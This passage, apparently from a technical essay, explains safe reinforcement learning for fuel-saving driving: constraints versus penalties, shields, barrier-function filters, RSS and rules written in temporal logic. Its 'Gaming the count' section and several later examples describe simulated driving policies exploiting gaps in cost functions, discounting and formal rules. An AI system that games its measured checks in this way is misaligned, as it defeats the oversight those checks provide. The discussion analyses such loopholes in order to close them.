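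A limit at every step requires less counting but more prediction. A car doing 50 km/h that is 5 m from the line when the light turns red can't stop in time however hard it brakes. To avoid getting into that position, the policy needs a good prediction of what each action will lead to.

### When is a limit the same as a penalty?

The Lagrangian method trains the policy on a penalty. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that a constraint is, in one sense, a penalty with the right weight.

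For any penalty λ, take the best score a policy can reach after subtracting the penalty, and add λ·d for the violations the limit allows. The result is never lower than the best return possible under the limit. In the fuel example, a penalty of 50 ml gives 4.9 ml per trip, 100 ml gives 1 ml, and 72 ml gives the lowest result, 0.72 ml, which is exactly what the best policy saves under the limit. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest result and the best return under the limit. Paternain and colleagues showed that it is zero for constrained problems in general, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy does strictly better than the limit requires.

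The proof relies on mixing policies. If a car follows one policy on some trips and another on the rest, its average reward and average safety violations lie on the straight line between those of the two policies. The curve of best trade-offs therefore never bends inward, and every point on it is optimal for some penalty on violations. A neural network can't represent every possible policy, but the resulting error shrinks as the network becomes more expressive.

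The theorem doesn't cover an outright ban, because no policy can do strictly better than a limit of zero red lights. Setting d = 0 also means the update rule can raise the penalty but never lower it. This does no harm in the fuel example, since any penalty above 72 ml enforces the ban.

Even where the gap is zero, the right penalty may not lead to the right policy. At a penalty of exactly 72 ml, the car neither gains nor loses by running a light on a fast road, so running none of them, 5% of them or all of them gives the same score. Only the policies that run at most 5% meet the limit. In real traffic the savings vary from one light to the next, so some penalty would separate the 1,000 violations that save the most fuel from the others. The problem is therefore more serious in simple examples than it would be on most roads.

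In some tasks, no fixed weights on the rewards can make a learner meet its limits. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remainder as possible at a base between them. If one region gives more reward, the robot has no reason to visit the other. If both give the same reward, it can still ignore one of them without losing any. The robot could divide its time correctly by choosing at random between the two available moves, but no fixed weights make it do so.

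They solve this by feeding the multiplier to the policy as an input and updating the multiplier even after training. They prove that the robot then meets its limits in the long run and earns a nearly optimal reward. With this method, the cars in the fuel example would stop at every light for 19 periods and run every fast one in the 20th. That meets the average limit, but no regulator would accept it, so the method suits patrolling better than traffic law.

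*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a single reward that depends only on the current situation and action cannot rank all policies the way a constraint does, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets. The ranking they tested puts every policy that meets the limit above every policy that doesn't. It ranks policies that meet the limit by reward, and the others by how close they come to meeting it.

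Three policies from the fuel example show why a weighted sum of fuel savings and violations can't reproduce the ranking that a limit gives. The first policy runs no red lights and saves no fuel. The second runs 0.01 lights per trip and saves 0.72 ml, and the third runs 0.02 and saves 1.44 ml. With a limit of 0.01, the second is best and the third is worst. But the third differs from the second by the same number of violations and the same saving as the second differs from the first. If a weighted sum scores the second above the first, it must therefore score the third highest, even though the third breaks the limit.

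This doesn't contradict the duality result, which concerns only the best achievable return. Skalse and Abate note that any fixed, non-random policy is optimal under some reward, though the designer would first have to know which policy to aim for. They care about the whole ranking of policies because training on a complex task rarely finds the best one. When training stops at a mediocre policy, the reward should at least rank a mediocre lawful policy above a mediocre unlawful one.

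The duality result also assumes that the learner faces one fixed set of probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which one of the probabilities could lie anywhere in a range. The duality gap is then zero only if the range shrinks to a single value. A similar gap may arise for a car whose designer doesn't know how long red lights will last in the next city.

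### Gaming the count

A constraint limits only the violations that the software counts. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constrained learning therefore leaves the design problem unsolved, since a badly designed cost function can make a system unsafe just as a badly designed reward can. They reply that designers can learn cost functions from human feedback, as they already do with rewards, and they conjecture that separating instructions into "do"s and "don't"s makes safety easier to learn. This is a reason to combine constraints with human feedback, but it doesn't answer the objection.

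Some cars in the Tartu simulation avoided a penalty by driving round the end of the red-light line. They would have evaded a constraint too, because the simulator recorded no violation. A Lagrangian method would have counted the detour as compliance and lowered the multiplier, so the better the detour worked, the smaller the penalty for ordinary violations would have become.

Achiam and colleagues discount future costs in the same way as rewards, which can also create a loophole. If a simulator takes ten steps a second and γ is 0.99, running a red light one minute into the trip counts as only 0.0024 of a violation. A policy could run four such lights on every trip and stay within a limit of 0.01. The Safety Gym tests avoid this by adding up costs over a whole run without discounting.

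Eco-driving papers may refer to "safety constraints" without setting up a constrained optimization problem. In *Hierarchical Eco-Driving Based on Safety Off-line Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated hybrid truck to follow another truck through several junctions with traffic lights. Their safety measures were a weighted term in the reward and a rule-based check on the policy's actions. The truck used 2.6% more fuel than a calculated optimum. Zhao and colleagues call the learned strategy "very safe" because the gap to the truck in front always stayed above zero.

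A truck driving 10 cm behind another would pass the same test. Nothing suggests that any truck in the study drove that close, but if a designer used this test as the safety constraint, a policy could tailgate for the whole trip to save fuel without ever violating it.

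## Can a component outside the learned controller enforce the rules?

A safety filter outside the learned policy can stop the car from breaking a rule on the road, whether the policy has learned to drive carefully or only to save fuel. A constraint applied during training influences what the policy learns, but it does not stop the finished policy from breaking a rule. However, the filter enforces only the rules engineers have given it, and only while its assumptions about the car, the sensors and other drivers are true.

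Road testing alone could hardly provide the same assurance. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye put the human rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of driving. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start over after any change to the planning software. The researchers therefore argue for explicit rules and a proof that a car following them won't cause a crash.

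### Shields

A *shield* is a filter that engineers generate from a rule written in formal logic. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain how to build one. In their notation, "never enter the junction on red" would be:

G(red → ¬enter)

G means "at every step", the arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The shield also needs a rough model of what the car and the traffic light can do next. An algorithm turns the rule and the model into a game. The environment controls the light, the car chooses an action, and the car loses if it ever breaks the rule. The algorithm then finds every situation from which the car can avoid losing, whatever the light does. On the road, the shield allows an action only if it leads to one of those situations.

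A shield therefore has to intervene well before a violation. Suppose amber lasts three seconds and the model limits braking to 3 m/s². At 50 km/h, the car needs 32 m to stop and covers 42 m during amber, so wherever it is when the light changes, it can either stop or cross the line before red. At 100 km/h, it needs 129 m to stop but covers only 83 m during amber. If it is 100 m from the line when the light changes, it can neither stop in time nor cross before red.

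To keep the rule, the shield has to slow the car to about 65 km/h by the time it is 54 m from the line, even if the light is green. For the 1,500 kg petrol car, slowing down and speeding up again would use about 42 ml of fuel at every green light. If the model allows braking at 6 m/s², the car can approach at 100 km/h, but it can then keep the rule only if the road is dry enough for such hard braking.

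Engineers can put the shield before or after the policy. If it comes before, it gives the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from. If it comes after, it checks the action the policy chose and substitutes a permitted one if necessary. The policy can also rank several actions, in which case the shield takes the first safe one. A shield placed after the policy works even if engineers can no longer retrain the policy.

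Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on a simulated car that learned to drive clockwise round a block. The shield took two seconds to build and enforced the rule that the car must not hit the walls. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. The simulation was very simple, though. The car moved a fixed distance at each step, and the walls were the only hazard.

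### Control barrier functions

Shields choose among a limited number of situations and actions, whereas a car's speed and braking vary continuously. A *control barrier function* suits continuous control better. It is a formula, h(x), that is zero or positive when the car's state x is safe and negative when it is not. For following another vehicle, h could be the gap minus the smallest gap allowed. The filter requires that:

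dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. When h is large, the car may approach the limit quickly. As h shrinks, the car has to approach more slowly, and at h = 0 it may not get any closer. At each moment, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise (u − u_policy)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The policy proposes an action, u_policy, and the car carries out an action, u. If u_policy meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter changes it by the smallest amount needed to meet the condition.

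The gap between two vehicles needs an extra step, because braking changes the car's acceleration immediately but its speed only gradually. Engineers therefore use a version that also includes the second derivative of h. Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for an Energy-Efficient Driver Assistance System*, used this version for a simulated truck. With their settings, the condition amounts to a cap on the truck's acceleration:

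acceleration ≤ (acceleration of vehicle ahead) + 0.8·(gap − minimum gap) + 2·(speed of vehicle ahead − own speed)

Suppose the truck is travelling at 15 m/s, its gap is 10 m more than the minimum, and the vehicle ahead is travelling at a constant 10 m/s. The cap is 0 + 8 − 10 = −2, so the truck must brake at 2 m/s² or harder. If the policy commands acceleration, the filter brakes at 2 m/s² instead. If the policy is already braking at 3 m/s², the filter does nothing.

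### A truck that learned to save fuel behind a filter

In Hailemichael and colleagues' system, the driver requests an acceleration and the learned policy chooses the gear and the torque at the wheels. The filter corrects the torque when necessary. The reward has five terms, weighted 0.65 for matching the driver's request, 0.2 for low fuel use, and 0.05 each for smooth torque, infrequent gear changes and keeping some engine power in reserve.

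Each of the first two reward terms is its weight multiplied by 0.1^x, where x is the error or the fuel rate as a share of its maximum. The fuel term is therefore worth 0.2 when the engine burns no fuel and 0.02 at the maximum fuel rate. Missing the driver's request by 14% of the largest request lowers the reward as much as going from zero to maximum fuel use. The reward has no term for collisions or for the gap, so it encourages the policy to keep its distance only indirectly, because corrections by the filter tend to lower the score.

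Hailemichael and colleagues trained the policy with a simulated driver and truck weights from 5 to 10 tons, then tested it on a different urban driving pattern. To imitate distraction, they made the driver ignore the vehicle ahead until the gap was under 50 m. Without assistance, this driver started 350 m behind the other vehicle and eventually hit it. With the system and its filter, they report, the truck had no collisions throughout training, even early on when the policy was still trying random actions.

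They measured fuel use with a more attentive driver, who reacted from 100 m:

| | Ordinary gear and torque control | Learned policy with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | 6.875 mpg | 7.31 mpg (6.3% better) |
| Typical error in matching the requested acceleration | 0.38 m/s² | 0.17 m/s² |
| Average gap | 15.5 m | 16.7 m |
| Smallest gap | 2 m | 2 m |

The researchers attribute the fuel saving to the policy's use of higher gears. It did not come from tailgating, since the average gap grew slightly. By then, the filter was making only small, infrequent corrections.

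The study is good evidence, at least in simulation, that a filter can protect a learner whose reward leaves out safety. It is weaker evidence that a filter can restrain a learner with a strong incentive to save fuel, because the danger came from the distracted driver's requests and from random exploration, and the policy was rewarded mostly for doing what the driver requested.

The filter would also permit some dangerous driving. If two vehicles are moving at the same speed, the condition accepts any gap above the minimum. With a minimum of 2 m, the truck could follow 3 m behind another vehicle at 90 km/h. If that vehicle then braked at 6 m/s², the truck would immediately have to brake at 5.2 m/s². The published optimisation sets no limit on braking, but a heavily loaded truck on a wet road might not be able to brake that hard.

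### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address this problem by making the gap depend on speed. Their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* or RSS, turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. It starts from five common-sense rules, which include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where the view is limited. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is:

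d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if that is negative. The car behind is driving at speed v and the car ahead at speed w. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car ahead brakes at no more than B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance in which the front car stops.

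Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. For illustration, suppose both cars are doing 27 m/s (97 km/h), the response time is half a second, a is 2 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The distance then depends heavily on how hard the rear car can be relied on to brake:

| Braking of the rear car (b) | Minimum distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 66 m | 2.5 s |
| 6 m/s² | 34 m | 1.2 s |
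| 8 m/s² | 17 m | 0.6 s |

Under all three assumptions, RSS would forbid the fuel-saving gaps of 3 to 6 m that the Buicks in the tailgating experiment kept at this speed. But a car that brakes well could obey RSS and still save some fuel by slipstreaming. With b at 6 m/s², the minimum distance at 90 km/h is 30 m, and the saloon behind the microbus got 5% better fuel economy at that gap.

RSS also specifies what the car does when the gap becomes too short, for instance because the car ahead slows down. After the response time, the rear car has to brake at b or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never rear-ends the car ahead, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B.

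A filter can apply the formula to each nearby vehicle separately. In same-lane following, each calculation produces a cap on the car's acceleration, and obeying the lowest cap satisfies all of them. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up for a vehicle approaching from behind. Such a requirement could conflict with braking for the car in front.

The RSS formula is stricter than some filters that researchers have used in simulation. The CIRCLES override allowed a 30 m gap at 108 km/h and braked at 3 m/s². At that speed and braking rate, RSS would require about 119 m with the other values above. *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev, 2019) describes a check for Ford's simulated car that requires a gap of 15 m plus the distance covered in three seconds at the closing speed. When both cars travel at 108 km/h, the check accepts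 a 15 m gap, or half a second of travel. The reward penalised short gaps, but the check did not prevent them.

### When the guarantee fails

All three designs come with proofs, but a proof only covers a car and a road that match its assumptions. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the shield only has to work where the model is right, so the game counts as won if the environment does something the model rules out. A car with a shield built for a three-second amber may therefore run the red at a junction where amber lasts two seconds, even though the proof is correct.

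The model of the vehicle can be wrong too. The truck's filter uses the vehicle's mass to calculate the wheel torque needed for a given deceleration. If it uses 5 tons for a truck that weighs 10, the truck slows only about half as hard as intended. Hailemichael and colleagues leave such uncertainties to future work. Their filter and simulator presumably used much the same equations, which makes the absence of collisions less surprising.

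A filter also depends on its sensors. The truck's filter needs a measure of how hard the vehicle ahead is braking. Radar measures distance and relative speed, so the filter would have to estimate the braking from changes in speed, which takes time. If a camera misidentifies a red light as green, a filter that enforces the red-light rule will let the car drive through it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent sensor systems should be able to detect every object.

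The assumptions about other drivers are the hardest to make safe. Suppose a car follows at the 34 m allowed in the table, and the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly. If the car behind takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s², it hits the car ahead at about 80 km/h. It has still complied with RSS, which assumes that no car stops that fast. A designer could assume that the car ahead may stop instantly, but the minimum distance would then be 79 m, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

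Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that no car can be sure of avoiding every crash. A car surrounded by motorway traffic can't escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it. The RSS guarantee is therefore only that the car won't cause an accident, not that nobody will get hurt. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified parts of the model, with separate cases for cars driving in the same direction and cars driving towards each other. Formal verification can find errors in the reasoning, but it can't show that real drivers never brake harder than B.

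A filter may also find no permitted action. Barrier conditions for several vehicles can conflict, as when braking enough to avoid one car means getting too close to another. One remedy is to keep a backup manoeuvre available, such as stopping in lane. The filter allows the policy's action only if the backup would still be safe afterwards. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters of this type and includes a motorway overtaking scenario. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) studies barrier functions that are "recursively feasible", meaning that if the filter has a permitted action now, it will also have one at the next step.

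An incentive to save fuel makes mistakes in the filter's assumptions more serious. If following more closely always saves a little fuel, the policy that saves the most fuel under an RSS filter keeps to the minimum distance for the whole motorway trip. If the car actually brakes at 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 6, the gap is 32 m too short throughout. The same mistake would rarely affect a cautious driver who seldom gets that close.

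A collision filter won't stop a car from running a red light at an empty junction. Alshiekh and colleagues name "never jumping the red light" as a rule that formal logic can express, but their car's shield contained only the rule about walls. The filters for the truck and for Ford's motorway car had no rule about traffic lights either. To add more of the law to a filter, somebody has to write it as precise conditions, which is much harder for some rules than for a red light.

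### Relying on the filter

Like the fixed red-light rule in the eco-driving simulations, a filter may leave the policy with no reason to learn to stop. Suppose the filter enforces braking at 3 m/s² at a red light. Whether the policy commands gentle braking, no braking or full acceleration, the car brakes at 3 m/s² and the policy receives the same reward. Training improves a policy by comparing the results of different actions, so it can't teach the policy which of these commands is better. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. In one of their illustrations, a policy got stuck on an unsafe action.

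A policy that always commands the car to drive on at red lights provides no backup if the filter fails. If the filter misses one red light in 10,000, the car will run one in 10,000. If the policy itself stops at all but one in 1,000, and the two fail independently, the car will run only one in 10 million. In practice, both may use the same camera. If they do, their failures will often coincide and the benefit will be smaller.

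The usual remedy, which the CIRCLES team also used, is to charge the policy for each correction. A common choice is:

penalty = w·(u_policy − u)²

The penalty is the squared size of the correction, multiplied by a weight w. At the red light, with w = 1, a command to accelerate at 1 m/s² differs from the enforced braking of 3 m/s² by 4 m/s², so the penalty is 16 points. The penalty for a command to brake at 2 m/s² is only 1 point, and the policy can reduce it further by braking harder. A fixed penalty for every correction would not indicate which of two unsafe actions was closer to being safe.

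Markgraf and colleagues tried several weights for the penalty on four simulated tasks, none of which involved driving. With one of their two learning algorithms, the penalty clearly improved results when balancing a pendulum and a small flying robot, and slightly improved them when managing a building's energy use. It slightly worsened results in a navigation task, where the best route ran close to obstacles. Too large a weight also worsened results in the pendulum task. In one of the tests by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot found the best route only without such penalties.

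The designer therefore has to choose a weight again, but a bad choice matters less than it did with the penalty for running red lights, because it won't make the car run the light while the filter is on. A weight that is too low leaves the policy reliant on the filter, and one that is too high makes the policy drive too cautiously. If somebody removes the filter, though, the weight becomes an ordinary penalty, and the policy may run the light if doing so still increases its total reward.

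Nageshrao and colleagues gave Ford's simulated car a fixed penalty for each action their check rejected. The software stored the rejected action with the same penalty as a collision, although no collision had happened, and trained the network on these records along with normal driving. After the main training, they let the car continue learning from its rejected actions for 30,000 more simulated drives. The number of rejections fell steadily but never reached zero, while it stayed level for a policy that had stopped learning. They suggest that the neural network's approximations and the rigidity of the check may explain the remaining rejections. Penalizing rejected actions can evidently reduce a policy's reliance on such a check, but this result gives no reason to switch the check off.

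### Filtering during training or only afterwards

For the fuel-saving car at a red light, the timing of the filter should have these effects, assuming that the policy receives no charge for corrections:

| Filter in training | Filter in use | What the policy learns | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | To drive through | Drives through |
| No | Yes | To drive through | Brakes late, when the filter intervenes |
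| Yes | Yes | To use less fuel when it can't drive through | Coasts early or arrives on green |
| Yes | No | Perhaps never to brake for the line itself | May drive through |

Adding a filter only after training makes the car obey the rule but wastes fuel, because the policy keeps its speed up for a crossing that the filter won't allow. The policy may also keep choosing actions that the filter overrides, so that the car alternates between accelerating and braking, which engineers call "chattering". If the filter is present from the start of training, the policy can't save fuel by driving through, but it can learn to save fuel by lifting off the accelerator early.

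*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If engineers train and use a policy with the same perfect filter, the best policy that training can produce earns as much reward as the best possible safe policy. A perfect filter blocks every action that could make a failure unavoidable and changes no other action. The proof also requires that each run starts in a safe state and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time.

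The theorem concerns what a policy can eventually achieve, so it doesn't contradict the finding that action aliasing can slow or stall learning. In tests on *Safety Gymnasium*, a successor to Safety Gym, Oh and colleagues recorded no violations during training, and final results matched or exceeded those without a filter. Constrained methods did far worse in Safety Gym, where they gave up at least two thirds of the reward to come close to compliance. But a perfect filter requires knowing every action that could lead to failure, and nobody knows this for city traffic. A more cautious filter, such as the shield that slows a car at green lights, also blocks some safe and efficient driving.

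Filtering in training can also help a policy learn to drive at all. When Nageshrao and colleagues trained Ford's simulated car without their check, it always ended up crashing. With the check, it learned to change lanes and pass slower traffic, and in light traffic it drove faster on average than a simple controller that stayed in its lane. A crash ended the run, so the check let the car gather more experience in each one.

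Some researchers use the filter's formula only to train the policy. In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) simulated several small vehicles crossing a junction with four entrances. The safety reward is zero when an action meets the barrier conditions and falls as the violation grows, down to a fixed minimum. Xu and Alrifaee did not use a filter to correct the vehicles, partly because calculating corrections for many interacting vehicles in real time is difficult.

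They compared the barrier reward with two ordinary safety rewards, one based on distance and one on time to collision. The score gave 1 point for each vehicle that got across and deducted 1 for each collision, and more for uncomfortable driving. Averaged over all the settings they tried, the barrier reward scored 7.2, time to collision −2.3 and distance −2.8. With the best setting for each, the barrier reward scored 8.5, time to collision 7.7 and distance 4.5. The barrier reward's main advantage over time to collision was therefore that it needed less careful tuning.

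Xu and Alrifaee also calculated how much a filter would have corrected each of the three best policies. Their measure of correction was 1.3% for the barrier reward, 1.9% for time to collision and 10.0% for distance. A policy trained with the barrier reward should therefore rely less on a filter than the other two. Without a filter, however, the barrier condition is again only a penalty. The simulated vehicles were also model-sized, with a top speed of 1 m/s, and each received the others' positions by radio. Today's cars can't count on surrounding traffic to send this information.

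## Can traffic law be written as constraints, and which rules may give way?

Engineers can write much of traffic law as precise conditions, but they have to supply numbers and exceptions that the legal text leaves open. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich did this for German motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They drew on the German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers.

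### Following distance, from law to formula

They first restated each rule in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. The restated rule for following distance requires a car to stay far enough behind every vehicle ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if those vehicles suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and shortens the gap, the car gets a fixed time to restore it.

Next, they turned each phrase into a test that is either true or false at any moment, such as whether two vehicles are in the same lane. Finally, they joined the tests into a formula in temporal logic, the kind of notation that shields use. Slightly simplified, it reads:

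G(same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s](cut_in_starts) → safe_distance)

G, ¬ and the arrow mean the same as in the shield's red-light rule, ∧ means "and", and O[0, 3 s] means "at some point in the last three seconds". So whenever another vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and did not start cutting in during the last three seconds, the car must be keeping a safe distance. That distance is the RSS minimum without the allowance for speeding up during the response time t:

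d = v²/(2b) − w²/(2B) + v·t

As before, v and b are the speed and braking of the car behind, and w and B are those of the car ahead. A program called a monitor evaluates the tests at each step of a recorded drive and reports whether the formula held throughout.

How strict the rule is depends on values that German law does not supply. Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² for the car behind and 10.5 m/s² for the car ahead. If both cars are doing 27 m/s (97 km/h), the safe distance is only 10 m, or 0.4 seconds of travel. The monitor would therefore reject the Buicks that followed each other at 3 to 6 m but accept a fuel-saving car that tailgated at 11 m.

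### How often human drivers complied

Maierhofer and colleagues ran the monitor on more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from drone recordings of German motorways. Each recording lasted several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Stay within the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Don't brake hard without a reason | 94.9% |
| Don't overtake on the right | 99.2% |
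| Don't hold up traffic | 99.8% |
| All the rules checked | 36.6% |

The low figure for distance is surprising because the required gap is short at equal speeds. Many of these drivers were presumably approaching a slower vehicle, which lengthens the required gap. A car travelling at 30 m/s behind one at 25 m/s needs a gap of 24 m.

Fewer than 2% of the vehicles broke more than one rule, since the violation rates for the separate rules add up to 65.3% and 63.4% of the vehicles broke at least one. The tailgaters and the speeders were therefore mostly different people, perhaps because a driver stuck behind another car can't speed.

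These figures are good evidence that ordinary drivers often break the rules as the group encoded them. They don't measure how serious the violations are, because the monitor counts a car that was slightly too fast for a moment the same as one that was far too fast throughout.

### Red lights and stop signs

In the group's *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff set out rules for junctions, including one for red lights. A car may not cross the stop line on red, or on amber if it could stop before the junction without braking harder than 4 m/s². This rule does not apply where a green arrow sign allows drivers to turn right on red after stopping, because a separate rule covers that case.

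Read literally, the amber part of the published formula seems to have a gap. It forbids crossing only if the car has been able to stop at every moment since the light turned amber, including the moment it crosses. Suppose a car doing 50 km/h is 40 m from the line when the light changes. It needs only 24 m to stop, so it should stop. If it drives on instead, it reaches the line after 2.9 seconds, while a three-second amber is still showing. By then it can no longer stop before the line, so the formula does not forbid crossing. A policy that saves 18 ml of fuel by not stopping could learn to do this every time. The formula would need to test whether the car could stop when the light changed and, if so, forbid it from crossing.

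For a stop sign, the group required the car to stand still for three seconds within 1 m of the line. About 90% of the vehicles recorded at two real junctions complied, but most of them never passed a stop sign and so counted as complying by default. The rate among drivers who did pass one must have been lower. Most violators rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just past it. For traffic lights, the group had data only from simulated vehicles, so the results there don't measure human behavior. About 18% of these vehicles broke the rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late.

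### What the formulas leave out

The junction rules assume that no police officer is directing traffic and that the car has a clear view. They also leave out pedestrians, cyclists and buses. Maierhofer and colleagues list these limits and plan to add pedestrians and cyclists later, so some of the gaps can be closed with more work.

Vague terms are a harder problem. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) calls traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". British law, for example, makes it an offence to drive without "due care" or "reasonable consideration" for others. Driving is careless if it falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver. A car that keeps exactly to the speed limit in bad weather may still fall below that standard, as *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) points out.

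The Munich motorway paper suggests that the law is vague because courts have to be able to judge cases without much evidence. Self-driving cars record their surroundings, so the law can be more exact with them. That works for following distance, where the car has measurements that a court lacks. It works less well for "due care", which also covers dangerous behaviour that nobody thought to list. Such behaviour would become legal if a list of formulas replaced "due care".

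Exceptions can be vague too. In Britain, a driver may not normally drive on a footpath, but has a defence if they did so to save a life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. To use that exception, a car has to decide what counts as a similar emergency. Reed and colleagues examined published responses to a consultation by the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales. Most respondents would let an automated car mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would let it do so to make way for an emergency vehicle, and about a third to keep traffic moving. Some would never let it speed, while others would allow speeding for 5 or 10 seconds, for instance to finish overtaking. The 178 respondents chose to take part, so the proportions don't represent the public, but the responses show that informed people disagree even about simple rules.

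The rules also change from place to place. A formula for German traffic law must account for the green arrow and include an assumed speed for motorways without a limit. The Munich group used 132 km/h as that speed when judging whether a car was holding up traffic.

Even a perfect formula, like a safety filter, depends on what the car perceives, including whether an exception applies. A car that may cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry has to distinguish the lorry from the last vehicle in a queue at a red light. If it mistakes the queue for a breakdown, it will overtake in the oncoming lane and classify the manoeuvre as lawful.

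### A blocked lane

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, with a solid line on one side and the kerb on the other. A car that treats traffic rules as absolute constraints gets stuck behind it, as in Gerdes and Thornton's simulation. German law lets a driver cross the line in this case. A designer can write that exception into the rule, but would need a similar one for every pair of rules that might conflict.

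The alternative is to rank the rules, as Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv, and describe rulebooks as the way the company specified its cars' behaviour.

In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a score. Zero means the car kept the rule, and a higher score means a worse violation. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent over the limit multiplied by the largest excess. For lane keeping, *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives a score of 1 m to a car that reaches 1 m into the next lane. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still slows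 as much as possible.

The designer then ranks the rules. If every pair of rules is ranked, the car compares two outcomes on the top rule first and looks at the next rule only if they tie. This is called *lexicographic order*, because a dictionary sorts words the same way, by their first letter and then their second. A planner that uses this order does *minimum-violation planning*. It keeps only the paths that violate the top rule least, then narrows those to the ones that violate the second rule least, and so on. Unlike a set of absolute constraints, this method always yields an answer, even if every option is bad.

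Censi and colleagues work through a blocked lane with four possible paths:

| Path | Stays blocked | Passes too close | Crosses the line | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the obstacle | Yes | Yes | No | Shortest |
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | Yes | No | Short |
| Cross the line | No | No | Yes | Longer |
| Cross the line by a wider margin | No | No | Yes | Longest |

They rank staying blocked as the worst violation and path length as the least important. If keeping to the lane ranks above keeping clear of the obstacle, the car squeezes past within its lane. If keeping clear ranks higher, the car crosses the line, but only as far as it needs to, because a wider path would be longer. The planner for their research car, a Renault Zoe, chose these paths under the two rankings. If the obstacle fills the whole lane, the car crosses the line under either ranking.

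The designer has to define "blocked" carefully, because a car waiting at a long red light is also not moving. If "don't stay blocked" ranks above "don't run red lights", and waiting at a light counts as being blocked, the car will run the light. The red-light rule therefore has to rank higher, or the definition of "blocked" has to exclude waiting at red lights.

### Fuel at the bottom

Fuel economy fits naturally at the bottom of such an order, where Censi and colleagues put comfort and progress. Take the 1,500 kg petrol car at a red light with an empty junction ahead, and write each option as a pair, with red lights run first and extra fuel second:

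- Stop: (0, 18 ml)
- Drive through: (1, 0 ml)

The car compares the first numbers. Since 0 is less than 1, it stops without comparing the fuel. It would still stop if stopping used 18 litres instead of 18 ml.

Fuel use still decides between options that tie on every higher-ranked rule. Braking late and lifting off the accelerator early both score zero for red-light violations. If they also tie on comfort and progress, the car lifts off early because that uses less fuel.

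Censi and colleagues prove the general version of this, which is that a new rule added below all the others can't reverse any preference the rulebook already expressed, though a rule added anywhere else can. A company could therefore add fuel economy to a finished rulebook without rechecking whether the car still stops at red lights, provided it puts fuel last and the planner follows the order correctly.

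The rules protect only against what they measure. If the safe-distance rule accepts an 11 m gap at 97 km/h, the car gets the same violation score, zero, at 11 m and at 50 m, so it tailgates to save fuel.

### A learned exception

Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, trained a policy to handle the blocked lane. They built 1,000 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, each with an 80 m stretch of road and an object blocking the car's lane, and used 800 for training. The policy took an overhead image of the scene as input and output how far the car should move sideways, which the software turned into a path for the car.

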